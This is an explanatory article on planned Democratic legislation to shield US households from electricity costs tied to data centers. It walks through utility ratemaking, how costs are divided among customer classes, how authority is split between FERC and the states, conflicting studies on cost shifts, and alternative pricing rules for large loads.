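# Democratic proposals to shield households from data-center electricity costs, November 2026

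## The November 2026 announcement and how power costs reach a household bill

Data centers are buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence and other online services, and the largest can use as much electricity as a city. To serve them, utilities have to build substations, power lines and sometimes power plants. After Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November 2026, they said they would introduce legislation to protect consumers from electricity costs tied to data centers. The dispute is about how to divide a power system's costs among its ratepayers (everyone who pays a utility's electricity charges), and specifically how much data-center owners should pay and how much utilities can add to household rates.

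On 6 November, three days after the election, Reuters reported that Democrats planned bills to shield consumers from data-center electricity costs. The story, by Courtney Rozen, cited lawmakers, congressional aides and advocates, and also ran in Claims Journal as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Rozen gave no sponsor or mechanism for the electricity bills, though she named Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts as a sponsor for two other kinds of legislation, on independent testing of advanced AI systems and on AI companies' liability for harm. Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate's Democratic leader and likely next majority leader, said at an event in Washington on 5 November that protecting consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centers would be among his priorities for 2027.

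No text or outline from a party leader or a committee has turned up since. One may well be circulating, but in mid-November outside experts were still reasoning from older bills. In *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026), Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that it was too early for sweeping predictions and that Democrats' earlier proposals offered some insight. The gap is also partly procedural, because any 2026 bill not enacted before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

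The two Democrats best placed to write the legislation had already disagreed in public about whether protecting consumers might include a moratorium on data center construction. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, told Politico in August that stopping data centers from shifting infrastructure costs onto other customers would be a top priority if he became chair (Siegel, 2026, *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*). He opposed moratoriums, arguing that developers would move to the places with the lowest standards. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he would consider pushing a moratorium if Congress could not pass federal guardrails.

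### The votes and the prices behind it

An early count, with some races still open, gave Democrats 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, including two independents, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). Whatever the outcome of those races, Democrats have a majority in both chambers but are far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump.

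On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and sided against the industry in 40 of them, according to *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (MW), roughly the average draw of 20,000 American homes. Five other Ohio communities approved outright bans. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Voters sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review requirements for industrial projects, including data centers.

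The result is lopsided, but the sample was self-selected, since data-center questions tend to reach local ballots where people have already organized against one. Several of the measures were also advisory. A March Gallup poll that Gioino cites is a better guide to general opinion. In that poll, 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, tied the votes to worries about energy bills as well as land use, but the measures mostly governed what a developer may build and where. Local bans are a poor way to control electricity bills because a town that bans data centers usually still shares a utility with the next town, and if that town welcomes one, residents of both may pay the same rates.

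Household electricity bills have been going up. The average price per kilowatt-hour (the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour) was 16.5 cents in 2024 and 17.2 cents in 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency. The November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts 18.2 cents for 2026 and 18.7 cents for 2027. The price would therefore rise about 10% from 2024 to 2026, then more slowly in 2027.

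A household's electricity bill depends on how much it uses as well as the price. In August 2026 households paid 18.16 cents per kilowatt-hour, 3.4% more than a year earlier, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). They also bought 7.9% more electricity, so total household spending on power rose by about 11.6%, with most of the increase coming from use. Cooling needs were higher than the previous August in 45 states. Heatmap's *Electricity Bills Were Higher Than Ever in July* (2026) put the average bill for that month at a record $217, using a price tracker that Heatmap runs with MIT, but air conditioning accounts for part of any July bill.

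The national average also combines very different price changes across states and customer groups. For all customers combined, the average price in August was 17.3% higher than a year earlier in Georgia and 18.2% lower in Connecticut. Industrial customers saw a larger percentage increase than households, 7.3% against 3.4%. A rising bill alone is therefore weak evidence that a data center caused the increase. Determining who pays for data centers requires evidence about particular costs in particular places.

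### What a household pays for

The price per kilowatt-hour covers generation (the power plants and their fuel), transmission (the high-voltage network that carries power from the plants to each area) and distribution (the local poles, wires and transformers that bring it to the house). Most bills also include taxes and a fixed monthly charge.

As a rough national guide, the American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by cities and other public bodies, attributes 58% of the cost to generation, 13% to transmission and 29% to distribution. On a $217 bill, that would be about $126, $28 and $63. The split varies widely between utilities and has changed over time. A 2026 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, and The Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found that investor-owned utilities' spending on distribution and transmission rose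 between 2019 and 2024 after adjusting for inflation, partly because of old equipment, while generation costs fell. Over those years, the retail price rose in dollars in nearly every state but fell in real terms in most.

A data center can affect each of the three parts. It may need a new substation or transmission line. It also adds to the demand for power, which can raise the price of generation for everyone who buys from the same market. In some regions, that price includes a capacity price, which power suppliers receive for being available at times of peak demand. The regional grid operator sets the capacity price by auction. A household can therefore pay more because of a data center that its own utility doesn't serve.

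### How a utility gets its money back

A utility doesn't bill its customers for a substation in the year it builds one. It raises the money from lenders and shareholders, and then recovers the investment over the equipment's useful life, which NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Energy Affordability* puts at decades in the typical case. The annual total that a utility may collect is its revenue requirement, and the usual formula is:

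revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the money the utility has invested and not yet recovered. Depreciation is the part of it that customers pay back each year. The allowed return covers interest for lenders and profit for shareholders.

Suppose a utility spends $40 million on a substation with a 40-year life, and the allowed return is 7%. In the first year, customers pay $3.8 million, made up of $1 million of depreciation and $2.8 million of return (7% of $40 million). In the second year, the rate base falls to $39 million, so the return is a little smaller. By the last year, customers pay about $1.07 million. Over the 40 years, they pay a total of $97.4 million for the substation, before taxes and upkeep.

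An investor-owned utility makes its profit on what it builds and generally passes fuel on to customers at cost, so it has a financial reason to favor construction. City-owned and cooperative utilities have no shareholders, but they still have to repay their lenders. A utility commits the money for a substation at the start, based on a forecast of who will use it over the next few decades, and recovers all of that money only if someone is still there to pay in year 40.

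### Rate cases and customer classes

Before an investor-owned utility can bill customers using the formula, it has to bring a rate case, a trial-like proceeding before the state utility commission. The utility files its costs and the prices it wants. The commission's staff, a state consumer advocate, large industrial customers and other parties file testimony and argue about them. The parties often settle; otherwise the commission decides. *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher* (Martucci, 2026) reported a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding that regulators had approved 64% of the dollar value of the increases that utilities requested over the past five years. It is hard to tell from that figure whether regulators were tough or lenient, since utilities choose how much to request.

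The first half of a rate case fixes the revenue requirement. The second half decides who pays it, and this is where a cost can move from one group of customers to another. The commission sorts customers into classes, usually residential, commercial and industrial, and a cost-of-service study divides the total among them in three steps:

1. Sort each cost by function: generation, transmission or distribution.
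2. Sort it again by what drives it. Some costs depend on peak demand, because the equipment has to be big enough for the busiest hour of the year. Some depend on the energy that customers use over the whole year, as fuel does. Others depend on the number of customers, as meters and billing do.
3. Give each class a share of each cost, according to its share of whatever drives that cost.

The principle behind the exercise is cost causation, the idea that whoever causes a cost should pay it. In practice a lot depends on the second step, because many costs have more than one plausible driver. Take an invented utility with a power plant that costs $100 million a year:

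| Class | Demand in the peak hour | Average demand over the year | Share of the cost, by peak | Share of the cost, by energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residential | 500 MW | 200 MW | $50 million | $38 million |
| Commercial | 300 MW | 150 MW | $30 million | $28 million |
| Industrial | 200 MW | 180 MW | $20 million | $34 million |

Households pay $12 million more under one method than under the other, for the same plant and the same use. Neither method is obviously wrong. The argument for using peak demand is that the utility had to have enough capacity for the busiest hour. The argument for using energy is that utilities often spend more on a plant to get cheaper power from it all year, and customers who use that power year-round get most of the benefit. Many commissions blend the two methods, and the parties in a rate case tend to favor the one that suits them.

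Like the industrial customers in the table, a data center draws a lot of power fairly steadily day and night, so a method based on peak demand assigns it a smaller share of costs than one based on energy. If a commission puts data centers in the same class as factories and large offices, those customers share any new costs the class brings. The alternative is a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms that a utility applies only to very large customers. Lauren Bridges, who studies digital infrastructure at the University of Virginia, told Edwards that Democrats might pursue separate rate structures for data centers, along with a ban on cost-shifting, direct taxes and changes to tax incentives.

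Once each customer class has its share of the costs, the commission approves the prices. Households pay mostly by the kilowatt-hour. Large customers usually also pay a demand charge, which depends on the most power they draw at any one time.

Big users pay much less per unit. In 2025 the average price was 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour for residential customers, 13.41 cents for commercial ones and 8.62 cents for industrial ones, according to preliminary data in EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. Much of the gap exists because a factory can take power at high voltage, so it needs little or none of the neighborhood network whose costs make up a good part of a household's bill. The price comparison leaves out what each customer costs to serve, so a data center's low price per kilowatt-hour doesn't prove that households subsidize it, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

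### What the state commission decides and what FERC decides

In a rate case, a state utility commission decides the revenue requirement, the allowed return, the split among customer classes and the final retail prices. Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of electricity between states and wholesale sales, meaning sales to a utility or another company that will resell the power. The act leaves retail sales to the states.

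The state commission regulates distribution, the simplest of the three parts of the household bill. FERC mostly regulates transmission. It approves the rates that transmission owners charge and, where several utilities share a regional network, the rules for dividing the cost among them, often by each utility's share of peak demand.

How the cost of generating power reaches a household bill depends on the state. Where a utility owns its power plants, as in much of the Southeast, the state commission reviews their cost in a rate case, as it does for the utility's other investments. In states such as New Jersey and Maryland, utilities and competing retail suppliers instead buy power through a regional wholesale market. FERC approves that market's rules, including those for the capacity auction. The state commission generally has to let a utility pass the resulting costs on to its customers,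 so bills can rise even if the commission is strict in its rate cases.

Federal rules divide the cost of the shared network among utilities, and state rules then divide each utility's share among its customers. A new data center can affect household bills at either stage. If it raises a utility's share of the regional peak, the utility's transmission charge goes up, and the state commission then decides how much of the increase residential customers pay. How far Congress may regulate the second division is legally contested. The federal government clearly has authority over the first, and FERC has begun to use it on its own. In June 2026 it ordered regional grid operators to fix their rules for connecting data centers or justify the existing ones, as Siegel reported.

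City-owned and cooperative utilities mostly set retail rates through their own councils and boards, without a state rate case. The main Texas grid is largely outside FERC's authority over rates.

### The bills that Democrats may bring back

The best evidence of what Democrats want is their rejection in September of the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House had passed by 417 votes to 3. *Democrats gear up to tank data center legislation* (Davidson, 2026) reports that Schumer called the bill a "fraud" and suggested that his party wanted more forceful bills from Heinrich and from Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Senate Democrats then blocked it because they said it did not go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). They also had an electoral motive. The bill's champion in the Senate was Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican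 in a close race that he later lost to the Democrat Sherrod Brown, and Democrats had suggested that the bill was meant to help him. Still, after rejecting this bill as too weak, Democrats would find it awkward to propose a similar one.

Schumer has since sided with Republicans to advance a permitting bill over an environmental group's protests, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Food & Water Watch demands Schumer step down over data center permitting bill* (2026). That bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), includes its own data-center charges, and Congress passed it on 1 December.

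These are the other bills of 2026 that Democrats may reintroduce or borrow from:

- the GRID Savings Act, Heinrich's bill, which applies to data centers of 150 MW or more
- Van Hollen's data-center bill, which Schumer mentioned alongside it
- the GRID Act, a bipartisan bill on new facilities of 20 MW or more
- the moratorium on new AI data centers from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York

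## When a data center raises other customers' bills

A cost shift happens when a utility takes on a new customer who doesn't pay the whole cost of its service, and other customers pay more than they would have if the newcomer had never connected. What they would have paid can differ a lot from what they paid last year. Bills can rise for years with no cost shift if storms and old equipment account for the whole increase, and a cost shift can happen in a year when cheap natural gas lowers everybody's bill. Researchers can't observe what a household would have paid without the data center, so they have to estimate it, and much of their disagreement is about how to do that.

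Average electricity prices in California rose 40% between 2019 and 2024, mainly because of wildfire costs, while data centers there grew only modestly. In Virginia, where data centers use more than 20% of the electricity, prices have risen less than average in recent years. The American Public Power Association took both examples from a brief by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research group that utilities fund. The examples are good evidence that data centers don't explain most of the differences between states, but they don't rule out a cost shift in Virginia, where prices might have risen even less without the data centers.

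A tax break is also different from a cost shift. Many states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax, which reduces state revenue and may hurt residents as taxpayers, but the lost revenue is not part of the utility's revenue requirement. Whether a data center gets a tax break therefore doesn't determine whether it pays the full cost of its electric service or leaves households paying for its power lines.

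### A 500 MW example

Suppose a hypothetical network costs $1 billion a year and serves 10,000 MW of demand, so customers pay an average of $100,000 per megawatt. A 500 MW data center then joins, and the utility builds new lines to serve it. The commission still sets one average price for all customers, now spreading the total cost over 10,500 MW.

The $1,000 million is the embedded cost, meaning the cost of the network that already exists. The new lines are the incremental cost, the extra cost that arises because one more customer has joined. The outcome depends on how large the incremental cost is:

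| New lines, per year | New average per MW | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Change for other customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | $97,143 | $48.6 million | $971.4 million | $28.6 million less |
| $50 million | $100,000 | $50.0 million | $1,000.0 million | none |
| $90 million | $103,810 | $51.9 million | $1,038.1 million | $38.1 million more |

When the cost of the lines rises from $20 million to $90 million, the data center's payment rises only from $48.6 million to $51.9 million. Under average pricing, other customers absorb almost all of the difference, whether it lowers or raises their bills.

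To find the break-even, let F be the yearly cost of the existing network, D the existing demand, C the yearly cost of the new lines and d the newcomer's demand. Other customers used to pay F. They now pay their share of the new total, D × (F + C) / (D + d). Subtracting one from the other gives:

change in other customers' bills = (D × C − d × F) / (D + d)

Other customers' bills rise only when the data center's incremental cost per megawatt (C/d) exceeds the existing average (F/D). Here the average is $100,000 per megawatt, so a 500 MW data center raises bills only if it adds more than $50 million in costs.

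The $20 million row illustrates the argument that growth spreads fixed costs. A utility has to pay for its existing poles and wires whether or not a data center arrives, so a data center that needs little new equipment takes on part of a cost that households would otherwise pay. EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026) describes how average cost changes as demand grows. It first falls, because the same fixed costs cover more kilowatt-hours, and later rises, because the utility has used up its spare capacity and has to build expensive plants and lines. New power plants can also lower the average if they are cheaper than the existing ones.

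EPRI adds that the cost of serving a data center should be compared with the utility's future average costs. A utility that already plans to replace its old coal plants will have a higher average cost in ten years, and a data center that joins now will help pay for the replacements. The data center can therefore cost more to serve before it raises other customers' bills than a calculation from today's costs would suggest. This assumes that the data center stays long enough to pay its share.

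The example divides costs by demand in megawatts. If the commission divided them by energy use instead, the data center would pay for more of the network, because data centers' average use is closer to their peak. Average use on the US system is about 55% of peak use, according to EPRI, while for data centers the figure is often 70% to 90%. Suppose the existing customers use 5,500 MW on average and the data center uses 425 MW, or 85% of its maximum. Dividing costs by energy would then raise the break-even from $50 million to about $77 million. New lines at $60 million a year would lower other customers' bills by about $16 million, rather than raise them by about $10 million as under the demand method.

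Discounts, by contrast, can raise other customers' bills. In the $20 million row, a utility trying to attract the data center might offer it a special contract worth $15 million a year. Other customers would then pay $5 million more than before, even though the lines were cheap.

### The price of power

So far the example covers only the network, but a data center's demand can also raise the market price of power. Customers who use 5,500 MW on average buy about 48 million megawatt-hours a year. If the price rose by $2 per megawatt-hour, they would pay about $96 million more, which is over three times what the data center saves them in the $20 million row.

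Whether this counts as a cost shift depends partly on the definition. The data center pays the same higher price for its own power, so in one sense it covers its own costs, and most of the extra money goes to power plant owners. But it still raises other customers' bills, and charging it for every line and substation it needs would not bring the price of power back down. The effect is strongest where utilities buy power from a wholesale market. Where a utility owns its plants, a new plant raises bills by the same rule as new lines do.

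### What happened to retail prices

The most widely cited evidence that growth in electricity use (load growth) lowers prices comes from a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, compared states' load growth with the change in their average prices from 2019 to 2024. States with 10% more load growth had average prices about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, after inflation. States with flat or falling sales tended to have larger price increases.

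The causation could run in either direction. Companies look for cheap and plentiful electricity when they choose a site, so data centers may go to states where prices were going to stay low anyway. The figure also covers growth in electricity demand from every source, including factories and electric cars. EPRI notes in its summary of the work that the link is weaker for residential prices than for the average price across all customers. If growth mostly lowers what businesses pay, the correlation is less useful for judging whether household bills went up.

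In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (June 2026), Watten and colleagues tried to separate cause from correlation for the years 2015 to 2024. The paper, a joint project of EPRI and the climate software company Watershed, uses the 1947 plan for the interstate highway system as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects where data centers go but has no other plausible effect on electricity prices. Data centers have clustered along the planned routes, probably because fiber-optic cables often follow highways, and the plan was made decades before the prices being studied. Highways also bring people and business, so the analysis controls for both.

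An EPRI brief (2026) reports that doubling data-center capacity caused residential prices to fall by 3.5% at a fixed level of demand. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, reported that EPRI put average retail rates 6% lower between 2019 and 2024. EPRI's approach is better than comparing state averages, but it depends on the assumption that the highway plan affects today's prices only through data centers. Warehouses and factories also locate near highways and share the cost of the grid, so the analysis needs good controls.

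*Who Pays for Growth?*, a 2026 MIT working paper by Meeks, Pless and colleagues, revised in October, found the opposite. It links data centers' arrival between 2010 and 2024 to individual utilities' prices and investments. A data center's arrival raised average retail rates by 2.7% and residential rates by 2.1%. On the record $217 bill of July 2026, 2.1% would be about $4.50. The effect was mostly at investor-owned utilities, where average rates rose by 5.6%, and it was larger in states where utilities buy power through a wholesale market.

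Meeks and colleagues also found that utilities invested more after a data center arrived and that regulators approved larger rate bases. That fits an investor-owned utility's financial incentive to build. Prices rose less where the data center led to fuller use of the grid. Both papers therefore support the view that spreading costs over more use helps customers, but they differ on whether this benefit has, on average, outweighed the new spending.

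It's hard to say which is closer to the truth. The study years overlap heavily, so timing alone can't explain the gap. EPRI is concerned with which states data centers choose, and a state average mixes utilities that serve many data centers with utilities that serve none. Meeks and colleagues track individual utilities, which is closer to the level at which a commission sets prices. But the highway instrument directly addresses data centers' choice of favorable places. Neither effect is large compared with the 33% rise in residential rates since 2019 (not adjusted for inflation) that Utility Dive (2026) reported from the Berkeley laboratory's latest update.

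A third group, at Rutgers University's New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), matched 2,277 data centers to electricity bills that households reported to the Census Bureau, across 24 states from 2014 to 2024. They found no robust rise in residential bills after a data center opened nearby, "at least not yet." This is evidence against a purely local effect. But a utility usually charges the same residential rate across its territory, so a cost shift would also reach households fifty miles from the data center. Comparing nearby ZIP codes with more distant ones could easily miss it.

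### How much of the infrastructure data centers pay for

Other researchers look at how much of the new infrastructure data centers pay for, rather than at retail prices. According to Cornell researchers whom Gioino cites, operators pay only about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. The data center in the 500 MW example would cover 38% of the cost of its lines if they cost about $143 million a year, nearly three times the break-even amount. Other customers would pay the remaining $89 million a year.

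If the figure is right for the country as a whole, the cost shift is large. Its significance depends partly on which projects count as "linked" to data centers, since a new transmission line often also replaces an old one and serves a growing suburb. It also depends on how many years of payments are counted. Comparing the full price of a line with a data center's first few years of payments would make its share look small, even if it went on to pay for decades. Data centers could be paying a low share of new costs even though retail prices changed only modestly through 2024, because utilities had not yet billed customers for much of the new equipment.

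CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) covered a study that found lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs. The same price increase takes a larger share of a small income, so even a modest average increase can matter a good deal to some customers.

Amazon has published figures suggesting that its data centers don't raise other customers' bills. It commissioned the consulting firm E3 to compare what the data centers pay with what they cost to serve. Amazon reported that a typical 100 MW site paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve in 2025, and that utilities could use the surplus to modernize the grid. If a utility with a million customers passed the full surplus on to them, each would save $3.40 a year.

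The surplus is plausible because it is consistent with the $20 million row, which covers a site that needs few new lines. But Amazon says only that its data centers pay more than their costs "in some regions," so the result doesn't apply to every utility. Critics cited by Power Magazine also object that a study of individual facilities leaves out the regional transmission and power plants that large growth may require. This omission is serious because fifty 100 MW sites together need a power plant, even though a single site may need almost no new infrastructure.

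It helps to know who funded a study in this field, but the findings don't divide neatly by funder. A Google-supported report from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy concluded that load growth can raise or lower prices depending on the supply of power, the design of tariffs and how regulators divide costs, which doesn't rule out data centers raising bills. *US retail electricity rate trends analysis* (DeCourcey and Saraswat, 2026), paid for by the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group of investor-owned utilities, found that rate increases had come mainly in particular regions. Berkeley's data from public sources are consistent with that finding.

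The most dramatic number in the debate comes from a Bloomberg analysis, cited by Gioino, which found that wholesale electricity prices had risen as much as 267% in five years near some data centers. That was the increase at the worst location. Bloomberg published the analysis in 2025, so the starting point was 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and natural gas was unusually cheap. Prices would have risen from there even without data centers. Utilities also typically buy power across a wide area, often under contracts that last for years, so a household doesn't pay the wholesale price at the nearest substation.

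The 267% figure is therefore better evidence of local shortage than of what anyone pays. A separate commentary from the Center on Global Energy Policy repeats the figure and argues that residential customers near data centers appear to be "footing much of the bill," but concedes that ratemaking is too opaque to show how much households are overpaying. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) likewise called the household share "surprisingly difficult" to establish, while Congress was debating bills to limit that share.

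### Spare grids and full grids

Nearly all the studies of retail prices end in 2024, when many grids still had spare capacity. Latitude Media noted that generation costs were also falling then because of cheap gas and cheaper renewables. Both conditions favor the outcome in the $20 million row, and both have weakened. Average US rates rose 2.6% after inflation from 2024 to 2025, according to Utility Dive's report on the Berkeley update.

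That increase doesn't prove that data centers have begun to push prices up. A literature review from the Center on Global Energy Policy attributes recent increases to a mix of regional pressures, including disaster recovery, fuel prices and work to strengthen the grid. Latitude Media reported that the Berkeley group's 2026 update still found that load growth was associated with lower rates. The July version, LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), has data through 2025, so the pattern may have lasted a year beyond the period the other studies cover.

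Another reason for caution is that the costs arrive late. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) follows counties from 2010 to 2024 and reports a "grid construction lag" of three years after the first data center. A data center that opened in 2023 might not lead to new construction until 2026, and customers would then pay for it over several decades. Data ending in 2024 would include revenue from that data center but miss much of the cost.

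When a grid has no spare capacity, a new customer can cost far more to serve than earlier ones did. At utilities that used to have plenty of room, a single data center may now justify a new power plant or transmission line built solely to serve it, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Pricing and Cost Allocation for Data Centers and Large Loads*. The article expects data centers to raise the incremental cost of service across much of the country. *AI for AI* (2026), which models electricity prices as data centers grow, explicitly contrasts its analysis with the studies that found lower rates. It argues that equipment shortages could make new power plants slow and expensive to build, and that households would pay part of the cost.

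Forecasts are more pessimistic than the historical studies. In July, Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs projection that the AI buildout would raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3% by 2028. In May, Fortune (2026) covered a study in *Environmental Research Letters* which found that average wholesale costs could rise 6% to 29% by the end of the decade, mostly because of data centers, though the model also included cryptocurrency mining. If generation makes up 58% of a household's bill and its utility buys all its power at wholesale prices, that increase would add roughly 3% to 17% to the bill. For Virginia, Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) cites a projection of $150 to $450 more per customer each year by 2040, if current rate structures continue and developers build everything they plan.

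The most detailed of the forecasts is for Texas. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) placed 371 announced projects, which would need 38,900 MW by 2030, at their reported locations on a model of the main Texas grid. They used the model to select which power plants, batteries and transmission lines to add. They ran it for May to October, using demand and weather from each of five past years, and estimated how the costs would affect household bills.

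With 2023 weather, households paid 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 1.12 cents of the increase, or 68%, and transmission charges for the other 0.52 cents. Across the five weather years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

Whether the grid could serve a data center depended heavily on location. Zhou and colleagues added 5,000 MW of demand at six places with no new infrastructure. In Houston, the grid fell short by about 34.5 gigawatt-hours over the season. In Childress, a small town in north Texas, the shortfall was more than 500 times as large. Two data centers of equal size can therefore fall on opposite sides of the break-even, which a state average would hide.

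Developers announce many projects they never build, which could make the Texas estimate too high. Zhou and colleagues tested this with only a quarter of the announced demand, and the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, well over half of the full amount. The estimate is more sensitive to how the market sets prices when supplies run short. Under the Texas rule that raises prices as reserves run low, the wholesale part alone ranged from 0.81 to 2.89 cents, depending on the weather year.

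Changing who pays for transmission made a smaller difference. When data centers paid none of the shared transmission charge, the total increase rose from 1.64 to 1.87 cents. Allowing new gas plants beside the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents, mostly by lowering wholesale prices. The model implies that, at least in Texas, a law making data centers pay for new power lines would leave most of the increase on household bills.

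## Charging data centers the full cost they add to the grid

Most people in this debate agree that data centers should pay their share, and many of the largest data-center companies have signed a White House pledge to protect other ratepayers. Agreement is easy partly because "their share" is vague. For the 500 MW data center in the earlier example, with new lines costing $90 million a year, it could mean about $52 million, $90 million or $138 million.

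### Four ways to price the same connection

The hypothetical network cost $1 billion a year and served 10,000 MW before the data center arrived. A regulator could charge the newcomer in any of these ways:

- Average pricing adds the new lines to the embedded cost of the network and charges every customer the same price per megawatt.
- Incremental pricing charges the data center for the new lines and nothing else.
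- Higher-of pricing compares those two amounts and charges the larger.
- Combined pricing charges the data center for the new lines and also for a share of the existing network.

F and D are again the existing network's yearly cost and demand, and C and d are the amounts the newcomer adds to each. The average charge is d × (F + C) / (D + d), the incremental charge is C, and the combined charge is C + d × F / (D + d). The table shows the results for cheap and expensive lines.

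| Pricing rule | Data center pays ($20 million lines) | Change for other customers | Data center pays ($90 million lines) | Change for other customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | $48.6 million | $28.6 million less | $51.9 million | $38.1 million more |
| Incremental | $20.0 million | none | $90.0 million | none |
| Higher of the two | $48.6 million | $28.6 million less | $90.0 million | none |
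| Combined | $67.6 million | $47.6 million less | $137.6 million | $47.6 million less |

Under incremental pricing, the data center's arrival doesn't change anyone else's bill. That protects households when the lines are expensive. But when the lines are cheap, the data center gets to use the whole network for $20 million, while a factory of the same size pays $50 million. Higher-of pricing would charge the data center $50 million in that case. Other customers gain if the data center costs less than $50 million to connect, and they are no worse off if it costs more.

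Combined pricing saves other customers $47.6 million a year however much the lines cost, because the data center always takes on the same fraction of the existing network. That saving also protects them if the utility misses some of the lines the data center made necessary, which are hard to identify. If the utility left part of the $90 million in the general cost of the network, other customers would still save money as long as that part was less than $50 million. Under incremental pricing, every dollar the utility missed would be added to other customers' bills.

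A utility that charges both amounts has to exclude the cost of the new lines when it calculates the average charge. If it added the $90 million to the average charge of $51.9 million, it would collect $141.9 million, and the data center would pay for part of its own lines twice.

Under cost causation, the data center's full cost is $90 million, the amount the system spends because the data center is there. The other $48 million goes toward a network that the utility had already built. There is a reasonable case for charging it anyway, because the data center uses the old network as well as the new lines, and everyone else who uses the old network pays for it. But a new suburb also needs new wires, and its residents normally pay only the average price. In this example, a promise that data centers won't raise household bills requires charging $90 million, and a promise that they will lower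 bills requires charging more.

### Why FERC has not let utilities charge both

FERC's policy on this dates from the early 1990s, when it was deciding what utilities could charge other power companies to use their lines. It let a utility charge either the average cost of the network, including any expansion, or the incremental cost of the expansion, whichever was higher, but not the sum of the two. Lawyers call the permitted approach "or" pricing and the forbidden one "and" pricing. FERC restated this position in a 1994 policy statement on transmission pricing.

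FERC wanted to protect the utility's existing customers, and higher-of pricing already does that. In the $90 million case, they pay the same as before. FERC also wanted the new customer to get the lowest reasonable price consistent with that protection, which rules out charging the extra $48 million.

FERC also objected to charging a customer twice for one service. A new customer that pays to expand a full network has arguably bought the capacity it uses. This argument works well for a new line that runs alongside a full one, but less well for a line from the data center's site to the nearest substation, because that line can't deliver any power without the existing network.

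Another reason is that the charge affects where a data center is built. Suppose the owner would pay up to $110 million a year before choosing a different site. If the charge is $90 million, the data center connects and nobody else loses. It goes elsewhere if the charge is $138 million, and other customers get nothing from it. A charge of $100 million would have left both the owner and other customers better off. The best charge for households is therefore the most that the data center will accept, but a regulator can't observe that amount.

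This worry is probably smaller for AI data centers than it was for the power companies of the 1990s. A 500 MW AI data center costs well over $10 billion to build and equip, so an extra $48 million a year is unlikely to change whether a company builds one. It could still affect where the company builds, or whether the data center connects to the grid.

FERC was also concerned about monopoly. A utility that owned the lines often sold power too, and it could have kept rivals out of the market by charging them twice for transmission. This concern mostly doesn't apply to data centers, because they don't compete with utilities to sell power. But the utility could still keep the extra money, so a combined charge helps households only if the utility has to credit that money to its other customers.

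Data centers have often not paid even the higher-of charge. A data center usually buys electricity from a local utility, and the cost of the upgrades is normally included in the network costs split across the region by peak demand. A customer pays separately mainly for equipment that serves it alone, such as a dedicated line. Combined pricing would therefore raise the charge from about $52 million to $138 million for a data center whose upgrades are part of the shared network.

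Consumer advocates from five states argued in July that FERC's recent order on connecting large customers to PJM Interconnection failed to settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia.

### What BAAJA charges

President Trump signed BAAJA on 3 December, according to the bill tracker LegiList. Much of the detailed reporting on its data-center charges dates from October and describes the bill as introduced. Harder (2026), in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*, reported that data centers would pay both their share of the existing transmission network and the added transmission cost of serving them. She called this a reversal of decades of federal pricing policy.

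According to Harder, the October version went beyond transmission and would make new data centers of at least 20 MW pay the costs they add across the power system, including generation, storage and distribution. Federal and state regulators could charge them more than that and use the excess to lower other customers' bills. Ari Peskoe, director of Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, told Harder, "I don't think we've seen it before," referring to the added costs and restrictions.

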